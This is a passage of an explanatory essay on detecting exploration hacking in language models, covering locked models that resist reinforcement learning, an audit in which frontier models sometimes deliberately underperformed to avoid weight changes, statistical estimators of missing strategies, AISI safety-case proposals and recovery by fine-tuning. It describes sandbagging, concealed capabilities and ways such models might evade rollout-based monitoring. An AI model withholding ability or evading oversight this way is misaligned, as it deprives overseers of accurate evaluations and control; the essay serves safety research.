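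The model also withheld only part of its ability in that experiment. Its accuracy on marked questions was about 80%, while the unlocked model reached about 98% after the same training. That gap is a forgone reward of 0.18, which would matter in a safety evaluation but is far smaller than the 0.70 in the two-world example.

All the recovery runs used GRPO on models from one family, so a different or stronger method might have recovered more. *A conceptual framework for exploration hacking*, by the same group, suggests that GRPO may be easier to resist than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that compares rollouts with a separately trained network's predictions instead of with each other. The group did not test this. They report that creating models that resisted reliably took careful design and many attempts, and Jang and colleagues conclude that resistance is hard to achieve.

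### An audit of frontier models

Jang and colleagues had trained these models to resist. They also audited leading models to find out whether they would try exploration hacking without such training. They divided exploration hacking into five parts: the model has to know that it is in training, tend to think strategically about this, work out a strategy, act on it, and keep it up while training changes its weights. The audit focused on whether models tend to think strategically, work out a strategy and act on it. Because the audit did not involve training the models, it could not measure whether they would keep the strategy up as their weights changed.

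Each model answered questions under several conditions. The least informative prompt stated only that the model was in reinforcement learning and that training would reinforce high-scoring answers. A more informative prompt also encouraged the model to think about the consequences, and the most informative one supplied the strategy of underperforming. Another language model then judged why the model being tested had given each response. It counted a response as exploration hacking only if the tested model underperformed mainly to avoid a change to its weights, and it put underperformance out of concern about harm in a separate category.

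The audit used WMDP, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and a task in which the model had to recommend one of four filters for harmful content. For the filter task, the prompt also gave the model a persona that opposed AI safety measures. In a final experiment, models received a neutral prompt and could get information about their training only by reading files.

| Task | Least information | More information | Full information |
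|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.2% | 0.2% | 7.1% |
| VCT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Choosing a filter | 1.7% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| VCT, information in files | 17.9% | 18.8% | 23.3% |

The figures are the average shares of responses that the judge classified as exploration hacking. Models differed widely. In the tests of dangerous knowledge, giving models full information lowered Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy by up to about 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. For most models, underperformance had more to do with avoiding harm than with avoiding training.

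The results with full information are weak evidence of what a model would do by itself, since the prompt recommended underperforming. Jang and colleagues also note that some of the high rates on the filter task came from explicit role-play. A longer description of the persona lowered the rate with full information from 13.8% to 4.0%, probably because more models treated the scenario as fake.

Jang and colleagues conclude that current frontier models do not attempt exploration hacking spontaneously. The first three rows support this, but the last row fits it less well. Each percentage in that row comes from 240 trials, 20 for each of 12 models, so 17.9% is 43 trials, 16 of them from Claude Sonnet 4. The counts for the least and the most information differ by 13 trials, which could easily be due to chance. The files therefore seem to have mattered more than how much they explained, at least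 for a few models.

Many models reasoned about their situation without acting on it. When the files contained full information, Claude Opus 4.5 read them in 13 of 20 trials, reasoned strategically in nine, and deliberately underperformed in one. A model that behaved like this in training would still produce many successful rollouts to reinforce. To have a 90% chance of completing 100,000 rollouts without a single success, a model would have to succeed only about once in a million attempts. Newer models have replaced all of those in the audit, so these rates may no longer be typical.

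### What counting would have missed

Jang and colleagues did not use unseen-species estimators, so the next two lessons are new inferences from their results. The first is about what to count as a species. Suppose an evaluator of the WMDP-Bio models treats each answer letter as a strategy. A model that chooses among the wrong answers at random soon gives each of them more than once, and a model with a fixed rule keeps giving the same letter to a question, so in both cases there are soon no singletons. By the earlier bound for a small number of classes, the expected missing mass after 100 rollouts per question is at most about 1.5% for any model, whether or not it withholds a capability.

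The estimate would be accurate, but the ability would stay hidden. Measuring forgone reward by letter wouldn't reveal it either. One of the four letters always earns 1, and any model can produce it. A model with 25% accuracy therefore forgoes 0.75 on average, whether it is hiding its knowledge of biology or has none. The locked model withholds the use of its knowledge to pick the right letter for each question, and letter counts contain no information about that.

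An evaluator could instead classify rollouts by how the model arrived at its answer, with "recalls the relevant biology and applies it" as one strategy. This classification is closer to the ability in question. But if a model suppressed that strategy completely, the strategy would never appear in the sample, and the evaluator would face the two-world problem again.

Varied text can be a misleading sign of exploration. Jang and colleagues compared the pairs of adjacent words or symbols in BigCodeBench outputs from locked and unlocked models. The locked model, which was withholding its ability, used a wider variety of pairs within each rollout, and its rollouts for the same prompt had fewer pairs in common. An evaluator who treated varied text as evidence of thorough exploration would have had more confidence in the locked model.

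The extra variety may be unrelated to withholding. The locked model had learned from examples written by a larger model and had picked up its style of reasoning. Jang and colleagues think this also explains why the locked model's score fell on a test of basic mathematics. There may also be more ways to write a faulty program than a correct one. Whatever the cause, the result shows that a model can produce varied outputs without exploring honestly.

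Reading the rollouts worked better than measuring their variety would have. Jang and colleagues had a separate language model rate how suspicious each rollout seemed. The ratings reliably distinguished the locked BigCodeBench model from smaller, honest models with similar scores, even when the rater saw only the final code and a short justification. On WMDP, the ratings failed when the rater saw only the model's actions and had only general instructions. The locked models wrote out their plans to underperform, so these results may not apply to a model that hides its reasoning.

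### Avoidance that slips

Unseen-species methods can still help when a model usually, but not always, avoids its best strategy. The sample may then include a rare strategy with a high reward. The table gives the chance that this strategy appears at least once, assuming independent rollouts.

| How often the model slips | In 1,000 rollouts | In 100,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
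| Once in 10,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| Once in a million | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Once in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

A slip has little effect on the estimated missing reward mass. If one of the 20 singletons in the 1,000-rollout example had earned 1 instead of 0.25, the estimate would have risen only from 0.005 to 0.00575, less than half the standard error. But the evaluator would know of a strategy that earns 1, and the forgone reward would be at least about 0.70 instead of 0.10. An evaluator should therefore look at the rewards of individual singletons as well as their sum.

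A single high reward isn't always good evidence of ability. On a four-option question, random guessing is right a quarter of the time. A program that passes every test is much harder to produce by luck, though the tests may be faulty. The evaluator can read the rollout and run the program against new tests. The evaluator can also give the model the first few steps of the successful attempt and measure how often it finishes, as Zhou and Li did with Countdown puzzles.

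An occasional success doesn't show whether a model is deliberately withholding a capability, since honest models also neglect useful strategies. The success rate later in training may be more informative. When only one of eight attempts in a group succeeds, GRPO strongly reinforces it, so an honest model should usually begin to succeed more often. If the success rate stays just as low after many such updates, training has found the strategy but isn't making it more common. The model might be resisting, but updates on other tasks could also be cancelling the gains, or the learning rate could be too low.

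## Adding a second sampler

A policy's own rollouts cannot put a useful upper limit on its forgone reward, because the policy may almost never use its best strategy. An evaluator can address this by adding a *reference sampler*, a second source of rollouts that the policy does not control, such as an older model that the developer trusts or people attempting the same task. The reference sampler may find a good strategy that the policy never uses and that the policy's frequency counts could not reveal.

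### Estimating a total from two lists

Ecologists have long compared two samples to estimate the size of a population. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, put them back and later take a second catch. If 80% of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably included about 80% of all the fish in the lake. The estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂/m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of fish in both. This is the *Lincoln–Petersen estimator*, the simplest form of *capture–recapture*.

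Suppose a policy and a reference sampler each find 100 strategies, and 80 of these are the same. The estimated total is 100 × 100/80 = 125. The two samplers have found 120 strategies between them, so about five seem to be missing. If there are 50 more strategies that neither sampler produces, the lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 125 while the true total rises to 175.

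The formula assumes that the lists are independent, so that the reference is as likely to find a strategy the policy missed as one the policy found. In the example, the reference found 80 of the policy's 100 strategies, which is odds of 4 to 1. It also found 20 strategies that the policy missed. If the odds of finding a strategy the policy missed were also 4 to 1, five strategies remain unseen. If those odds were 11 times lower, 55 remain unseen, and the lists fit both cases exactly.

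*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) recommends testing how the answer changes as this factor varies over a plausible range. An expert may be able to suggest one for two or three lists, but with more lists it is hard to know even whether the factor should be above or below 1. If a policy chooses what to leave out, the evaluator has no obvious upper limit for the factor.

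Honest samplers can also make the estimate too low. In another invented example, each sampler has a 90% chance of finding each of 100 easy strategies and a 10% chance of finding each of 100 hard ones. Each sampler finds about 100 strategies, and both find about 82 of the same ones, so the estimate is about 122 instead of 200. For language models trained on similar text, many of the same strategies are probably easy to find.

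Sorting errors can instead raise the estimate. If the evaluator fails to recognise ten of the 80 shared strategies as the same, the estimate rises from 125 to 143.

### Populations that avoid being counted

Some wild birds are much harder to catch than others. According to *Limited catching bias in a wild population of birds*, certain types of great tit and cliff swallow tend to evade capture. Researchers have looked for such biases by comparing trapping methods. They found, for example, that mist nets catch a larger share of young wading birds than cannon nets do. But they can't tell from this comparison which method is biased, or whether some birds escape both.

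Animals that become wary after being trapped once cause the opposite error. Fewer of them turn up in both samples, so the estimate is too high. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* considers this as a possible reason its estimates exceeded the accepted range of 1,500 to 2,000 people, but also argues that the accepted range was probably too low. A policy that had seen the reference's rollouts and deliberately used different strategies would have a similar effect. An evaluator therefore can't assume the error is always in the same direction.

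A dispute about modern slavery in the UK shows how much the assumptions can matter when people are hiding. The government estimated that there were 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims in 2013, using *multiple systems estimation*, which extends capture–recapture to several lists. *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2019) re-examined a version with five lists, from the police, other government bodies, local authorities, non-governmental organisations and the public. Only 2,744 people appeared on any of them.

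With five lists, a model can allow for pairs of lists that share more or fewer people than chance would produce. However, a person can appear on only 31 combinations of lists, and a model that allows for every kind of relationship between the lists has 32 unknowns, so the analysts have to assume something. The original team assumed no additional relationships among three or more lists. Whitehead and colleagues tried several alternatives.

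| Relationships between lists in the model | Estimated victims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Selected pairs (original analysis) | 11,313 | 9,889 to 13,063 |
| All pairs | 11,233 | 6,155 to 20,761 |
| Selected pairs and groups of three | 5,552 | 4,407 to 7,485 |
| All pairs and groups of three | 3,392 | 2,751 to 64,373 |

The first and third intervals do not overlap, although both analyses used standard procedures to select the relationships. For the last row, Whitehead and colleagues had to replace most of the zero counts with 0.1 to get a usable answer. They also point out that several agencies may notice a careless trafficker, while a competent trafficker may escape them all. They conclude that the method is unsuitable for this purpose.

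*Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020) defended the method. Bernard Silverman, the statistician who produced the government's estimate, has acknowledged part of the problem. His paper *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery* found that a small minority of the candidate models lead to quite different totals, and that an analyst using another fitting method might end up with one of them.

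The problem can arise even if nobody is hiding. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that when animals differ in how easy they are to catch, populations of very different sizes can produce essentially the same data. A larger sample does not solve this. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives an example with five rounds of trapping in which 100 animals are caught at least once. The two rows use different but reasonable curves for how the chance of capture varies between animals.

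| Assumed curve | Caught once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times | Predicted never caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-normal | 38.1% | 23.1% | 16.5% | 12.8% | 9.5% | 83 |
| Beta | 38.1% | 23.1% | 16.6% | 12.7% | 9.5% | 156 |

In another of Link's examples, every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught during the study. Two curves give identical expected frequencies, but one predicts 15 uncaught animals and the other 22. A known minimum chance of capture therefore limits the number of uncaught animals but does not determine it. *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes* (Mao, 2008) reviews the debate that followed. The population size can be identifiable within one family of curves, but the same problem arises when an analyst has to choose between families.

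### Proposals from the UK AI Security Institute

An evaluator needs to know whether the policy is missing a valuable strategy, not how many strategies exist. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, have suggested ways to measure this. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe. The argument depends on training the agent to its best performance in a debate game that rewards honesty, so it requires "exploration guarantees", evidence that the agent is not missing high reward from strategies it has not explored.

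Buhl and colleagues say this goal has the advantage that the developer does not have to define or detect scheming. If the reward function is good, the developer only has to show that little reward is missing. They say nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust guarantee, and they strongly expect that doing so will require new methods that examine the model's internals. Three of their suggestions also appear as open problems in AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of its research agenda.

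The first approach is to draw n attempts from a trusted model and keep the best. If the trusted model succeeds 2% of the time, the best of 64 attempts succeeds 73% of the time. This result is meant to estimate the least a model should be able to discover with more training. If a policy at least as capable as the trusted model still succeeds only 5% of the time after a long training run, the evaluator has reason to investigate.

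Drawing many attempts for every task takes a lot of compute, so the second suggestion is to train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. Its training examples would have to come from tasks that someone had already explored thoroughly enough to know this amount. The model might learn to recognise missed rewards similar to those in its training data, but there is little reason to expect it to predict the value of a strategy unlike any it was trained on.

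The third suggestion uses the structure of debate. One player, Alice, supports an answer with a series of smaller claims, and the other, Bob, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The developer freezes Alice and keeps training Bob. If Alice's reward falls only a little, that is evidence that she was not exploration hacking. A large fall would show that Bob has found better ways to challenge her arguments.

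However, the same system plays both parts in the proposed training. If it avoids a counterargument whenever it plays Bob, further training may never produce that counterargument, and Alice's reward will stay high for the wrong reason. The system could thus resist Bob's reinforcement learning in the same way that the test is supposed to detect. An independent opponent would be more convincing, but it would have to be capable enough to find the counterargument.

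### Averaging the reward of missing strategies

The best-of-n proposal has a natural counterpart among the missing-mass estimators. The version here is new, although it uses only standard statistics. The evaluator first samples the policy and lists the strategies it uses, then draws m independent rollouts from the reference and calculates

(sum of rewards for reference rollouts whose strategies are not on the policy's list)/m.

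On average, this estimate equals the reward the reference earns from strategies missing from the policy's sample. Unlike Good–Turing, it does not use singletons, because the reference's draws measure the missing strategies directly.

Suppose each rollout earns either 0 or 1, and 30 of 1,000 reference rollouts succeed with strategies that the policy never used. The estimate is 30/1,000 = 0.03. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives a 95% upper limit of

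0.03 + √(ln 20/2,000) ≈ 0.07.

This limit holds for any rewards between 0 and 1. When rewards can only be 0 or 1, an exact binomial calculation gives a tighter limit of about 0.04.

The limit holds even if the policy is adversarial, because the policy can control which strategies it leaves out but not what the reference draws. The limit applies only to that reference. Another reference might earn a reward of 0.5, or none, from strategies missing from the same list.

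The estimate also differs from the forgone reward. If the policy earns 0.30 on average and can carry out even one of the 30 successful strategies, it would earn 1 by always using that strategy. The forgone reward would then be at least 0.70, however rarely the reference uses the strategy. One verified success can therefore give a large lower bound on the forgone reward, provided the strategy works reliably and does not exploit a mistake in the grader.

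Failures by the reference, however many, don't give an upper bound on the policy's unexplored reward. If all 1,000 reference rollouts fail, the reference probably succeeds at most 0.3% of the time, but the policy may have a perfect strategy that the reference cannot find. As in the two-world argument, the evaluator would see the same rollouts whether or not that strategy existed.

The evaluator still has to show that the policy can carry out the strategy. One test is to give it the first few steps of the reference's successful rollout and see whether it finishes. A success is strong evidence of ability if the remaining steps are difficult. A failure is weaker evidence of inability, because a model that is hiding an ability might detect that it did not write the opening steps. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* lists text that the model would not have written as a possible clue that the model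 is in training.

The reference and the policy may also describe the same strategy in different words. If the judge treats the two descriptions as different strategies, the estimate will be too high. To check for this, the evaluator can draw a second batch from the policy and have the judge compare it with the first. If the Good–Turing estimate was 2% but the judge labels 10% of the second batch as new, the judge is probably splitting strategies too finely.

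### The policy's probability for a reference rollout

A developer can also calculate how likely the policy was to produce the reference's rollout by multiplying the probabilities the policy assigns to the successive tokens. The calculation is the same whoever wrote the text, so the policy cannot distort the result. The evaluator only has to use the same prompt and sampling settings.

This makes it possible to measure probabilities far too small to estimate by sampling. But a strategy's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that use it, so the probability of any one text is only a tiny lower bound. If a rollout has 500 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 0.8, that exact text has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁸. Even a policy that uses the strategy in every rollout may give each text a probability this small, because it can express the strategy in so many ways.

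*Importance sampling* offers a way to estimate the sum. If p(x) is the policy's probability for text x and q(x) is the reference's, then

p(s) = average over reference rollouts of p(x)/q(x) if x uses strategy s, and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the reference uses the strategy in 3% of its rollouts, and the policy is one hundredth as likely as the reference to write each of those rollouts. The policy then uses the strategy with probability 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003. The formula requires that the reference could have written every text in which the policy might use the strategy.

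In practice, the ratio p(x)/q(x) is the product of hundreds of token ratios and can vary enormously. If its natural logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, reducing the typical error to the size of the probability itself would take about 70 billion rollouts that use the strategy. Most smaller samples would greatly underestimate the probability. An honest policy that merely writes in a different style could therefore appear to avoid the strategy.

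It may be more useful to look at where the policy's probability drops. Suppose the reference replaces an algorithm, and the policy gives high probability to almost every token in the rollout but only a one-in-a-million probability to the first words of the new plan. This would suggest that the policy can continue the plan but almost never starts it, which is what Zhou and Li found with Countdown puzzles. The policy might still start the same plan with other words, so the evaluator would have to test several openings. This diagnostic is only a suggestion, and it would not show why the policy rarely starts the plan.

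### Estimating events too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied importance sampling and other methods on a simpler problem. They chose inputs at random from a known distribution and estimated how often a language model's most likely next token would be a particular word or symbol. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model, and found the true probabilities by running it on about 4.3 billion random inputs.

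One method starts with an input and repeatedly changes one token, favouring changes that make the target output more likely. It then weights the results to correct for this preference. Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs instead of searching for an input that produces the target output. It splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 activations, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target output.

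Both kinds of method did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling usually gives an estimate of zero if the search finds no example. QLD can still give a positive estimate, but it depends on treating the two parts of the activation as independent.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest targets and that QLD tends to overestimate. Their method instead breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with a probability of about one in a billion, for example, can be split into 30 steps that each have a probability of one half. At each step, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target, copies them, and moves the copies slightly. It relies on a fitted model of which activations are typical, so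 its estimate is biased if that model is wrong.

When overestimates and underestimates were treated as about equally bad, Parulekar and Liu's method beat QLD on two of three small models and nearly tied with it on the third. When underestimates were treated as much worse, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator looking for a hidden dangerous ability may prefer that kind of error.

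This research matters for adversarial samplers because the two-world proof applies only to evaluators who rely on rollouts. A method that uses activations could in principle distinguish a success rate of one in a billion from zero without observing a success. *Probabilistic Methods*, from the international research fund the Alignment Project, gives a similar reason for supporting the work: a model might try to escape supervision by misbehaving only in the rare cases where supervision will fail.

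The existing experiments are far from that goal. They used models with one, two or four layers, and each event was a single token. A policy's reward may depend on thousands of tokens and on what happens when a program runs. In addition, the randomness in these experiments came from the inputs, whereas a policy can respond to the same prompt in many ways.

Even if the probability is accurate, a very rare success may be a lucky guess. Wu and Hilton similarly say that looking for catastrophic behaviour requires a definition so strict that a model could not meet it by accident. For the same reason, an evaluator would need a task on which a lucky guess is much less likely than the smallest success rate of interest.

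### Training on demonstrations and adding noise

A developer can also use the reference's successful rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, which does not depend on what the model tries. Jang and colleagues did this with locked models that had resisted reinforcement learning.

The model that answered biology questions with a search tool was trained on 2,560 rollouts without deliberate underperformance, half of which had the evaluation marker added. After ten training steps, accuracy on marked questions rose from 80% to 98%, the level the unlocked model had reached with reinforcement learning. Performance on VCT, which was not part of the training, returned to normal within 60 steps.

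The examples for the locked BigCodeBench models, which have 14 billion parameters, came from a model with 4 billion. Jang and colleagues kept only rollouts that performed well. The briefly locked model recovered in about 80 steps and the more thoroughly locked one in about 100. Both then performed as well with the marker as without it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found that training on even one example can restore an underperforming model's ability. A red team at AISI and partner organisations prepared two models that underperformed on some tasks and three honest ones, and a blue team tried to tell them apart. The blue team trained each model repeatedly on a single successful solution by a stronger model, which fully restored the ability of one underperforming model, Cedar. The team ran out of time to try this on the tool-use task where the other, Oak, underperformed, but a later test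 showed that it would have worked there too.

Recovery was easier than detection. By the end of the game, the blue team had classified only two of the five models correctly. Oak improved by about 35 points on its task, but the password that unlocked its hidden ability raised its score by only 13, so most of the improvement came from something other than removing the underperformance. One of the honest models also improved, by ten percentage points on a set of hard science questions.

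These results also help determine whether a policy can carry out a reference strategy. If a few training steps make a strategy common, the policy probably already had most of the necessary ability. This is close to Jang and colleagues' second sign of latent capability, a small change to the weights that makes the behaviour appear. But the score after training may overstate what the model had been withholding, as Oak's extra improvement shows.

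Adding random noise to a model's weights requires no demonstrations. A small disturbance may damage the tendency to underperform before it damages the ability. Jang and colleagues tried 31 noise levels, including zero, with three random seeds each. The locked model's score on BigCodeBench tasks without the marker fell steadily as the noise increased. Its score on tasks with the marker rose at moderate noise levels before both scores fell towards zero. An evaluator could treat the noisy copies as a second sampler, although they might all share the original model's blind spots.

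Noise was much less reliable in the auditing game. When the researchers chose the best noise level for each task, accuracy rose by a relative average of 9% on tasks where the models underperformed and 4% on the others. Choosing the best of many noise levels tends to raise accuracy somewhat by chance, so a small rise would not show that a model was withholding an ability.

Jang and colleagues describe their fine-tuning results as encouraging but expected. They created the locked models by fine-tuning them on a narrow task, and more fine-tuning or noise may easily undo such a change. A model that learned to underperform in some other way might be harder to restore.

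### Abilities beyond every trusted source

All the methods that use demonstrations depend on someone being able to produce a good one. In an invented example, a policy earns 0.30 on average but can secretly earn 1, and the best strategy from any trusted source earns 0.60. If the policy can carry out that strategy, the lower bound on forgone reward is 0.30, while the true figure is 0.70. Training the policy on the trusted rollouts might raise its reward to 0.60, matching the best trusted source, and the evaluator would have no obvious sign that the policy could still earn more.

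Training might also restore more than the demonstrations show. If a single tendency to underperform suppresses many abilities, removing it on one task could restore the others. This happened with Cedar, whose accuracy on most tasks rose after it was trained on a different task. Oak, however, underperformed on only one task, and training it on other tasks did not improve its score on that one.

The BigCodeBench result is promising because a smaller model supplied the examples. However, Jang and colleagues selected its successful solutions, so the experiment does not show that weak demonstrations would restore an ability the smaller model lacks. They suggest training on rollouts from weaker trusted models, or on easier tasks, but leave this to future work.

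*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* discusses what to do when good demonstrations are unavailable, as they may be for open-ended research. If developers can judge the results, they could use reinforcement learning, but a model could resist it by exploration hacking. If they cannot judge them, they would have to train the model on tasks they can check and hope that the improvement carries over. A model can defeat this approach by underperforming selectively, as Oak shows.

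A more capable reference sampler would cover more of the policy's possible strategies, but the developer may have less reason to trust it. If it is another version of the same model, it may withhold the same strategies. A mixture of people, older models and models from other developers is less likely to miss the same strategies across all its sources. Each new source can raise the lower bound by finding a better strategy, but an ability that none of them has won't appear in their rollouts, however many the evaluator collects.
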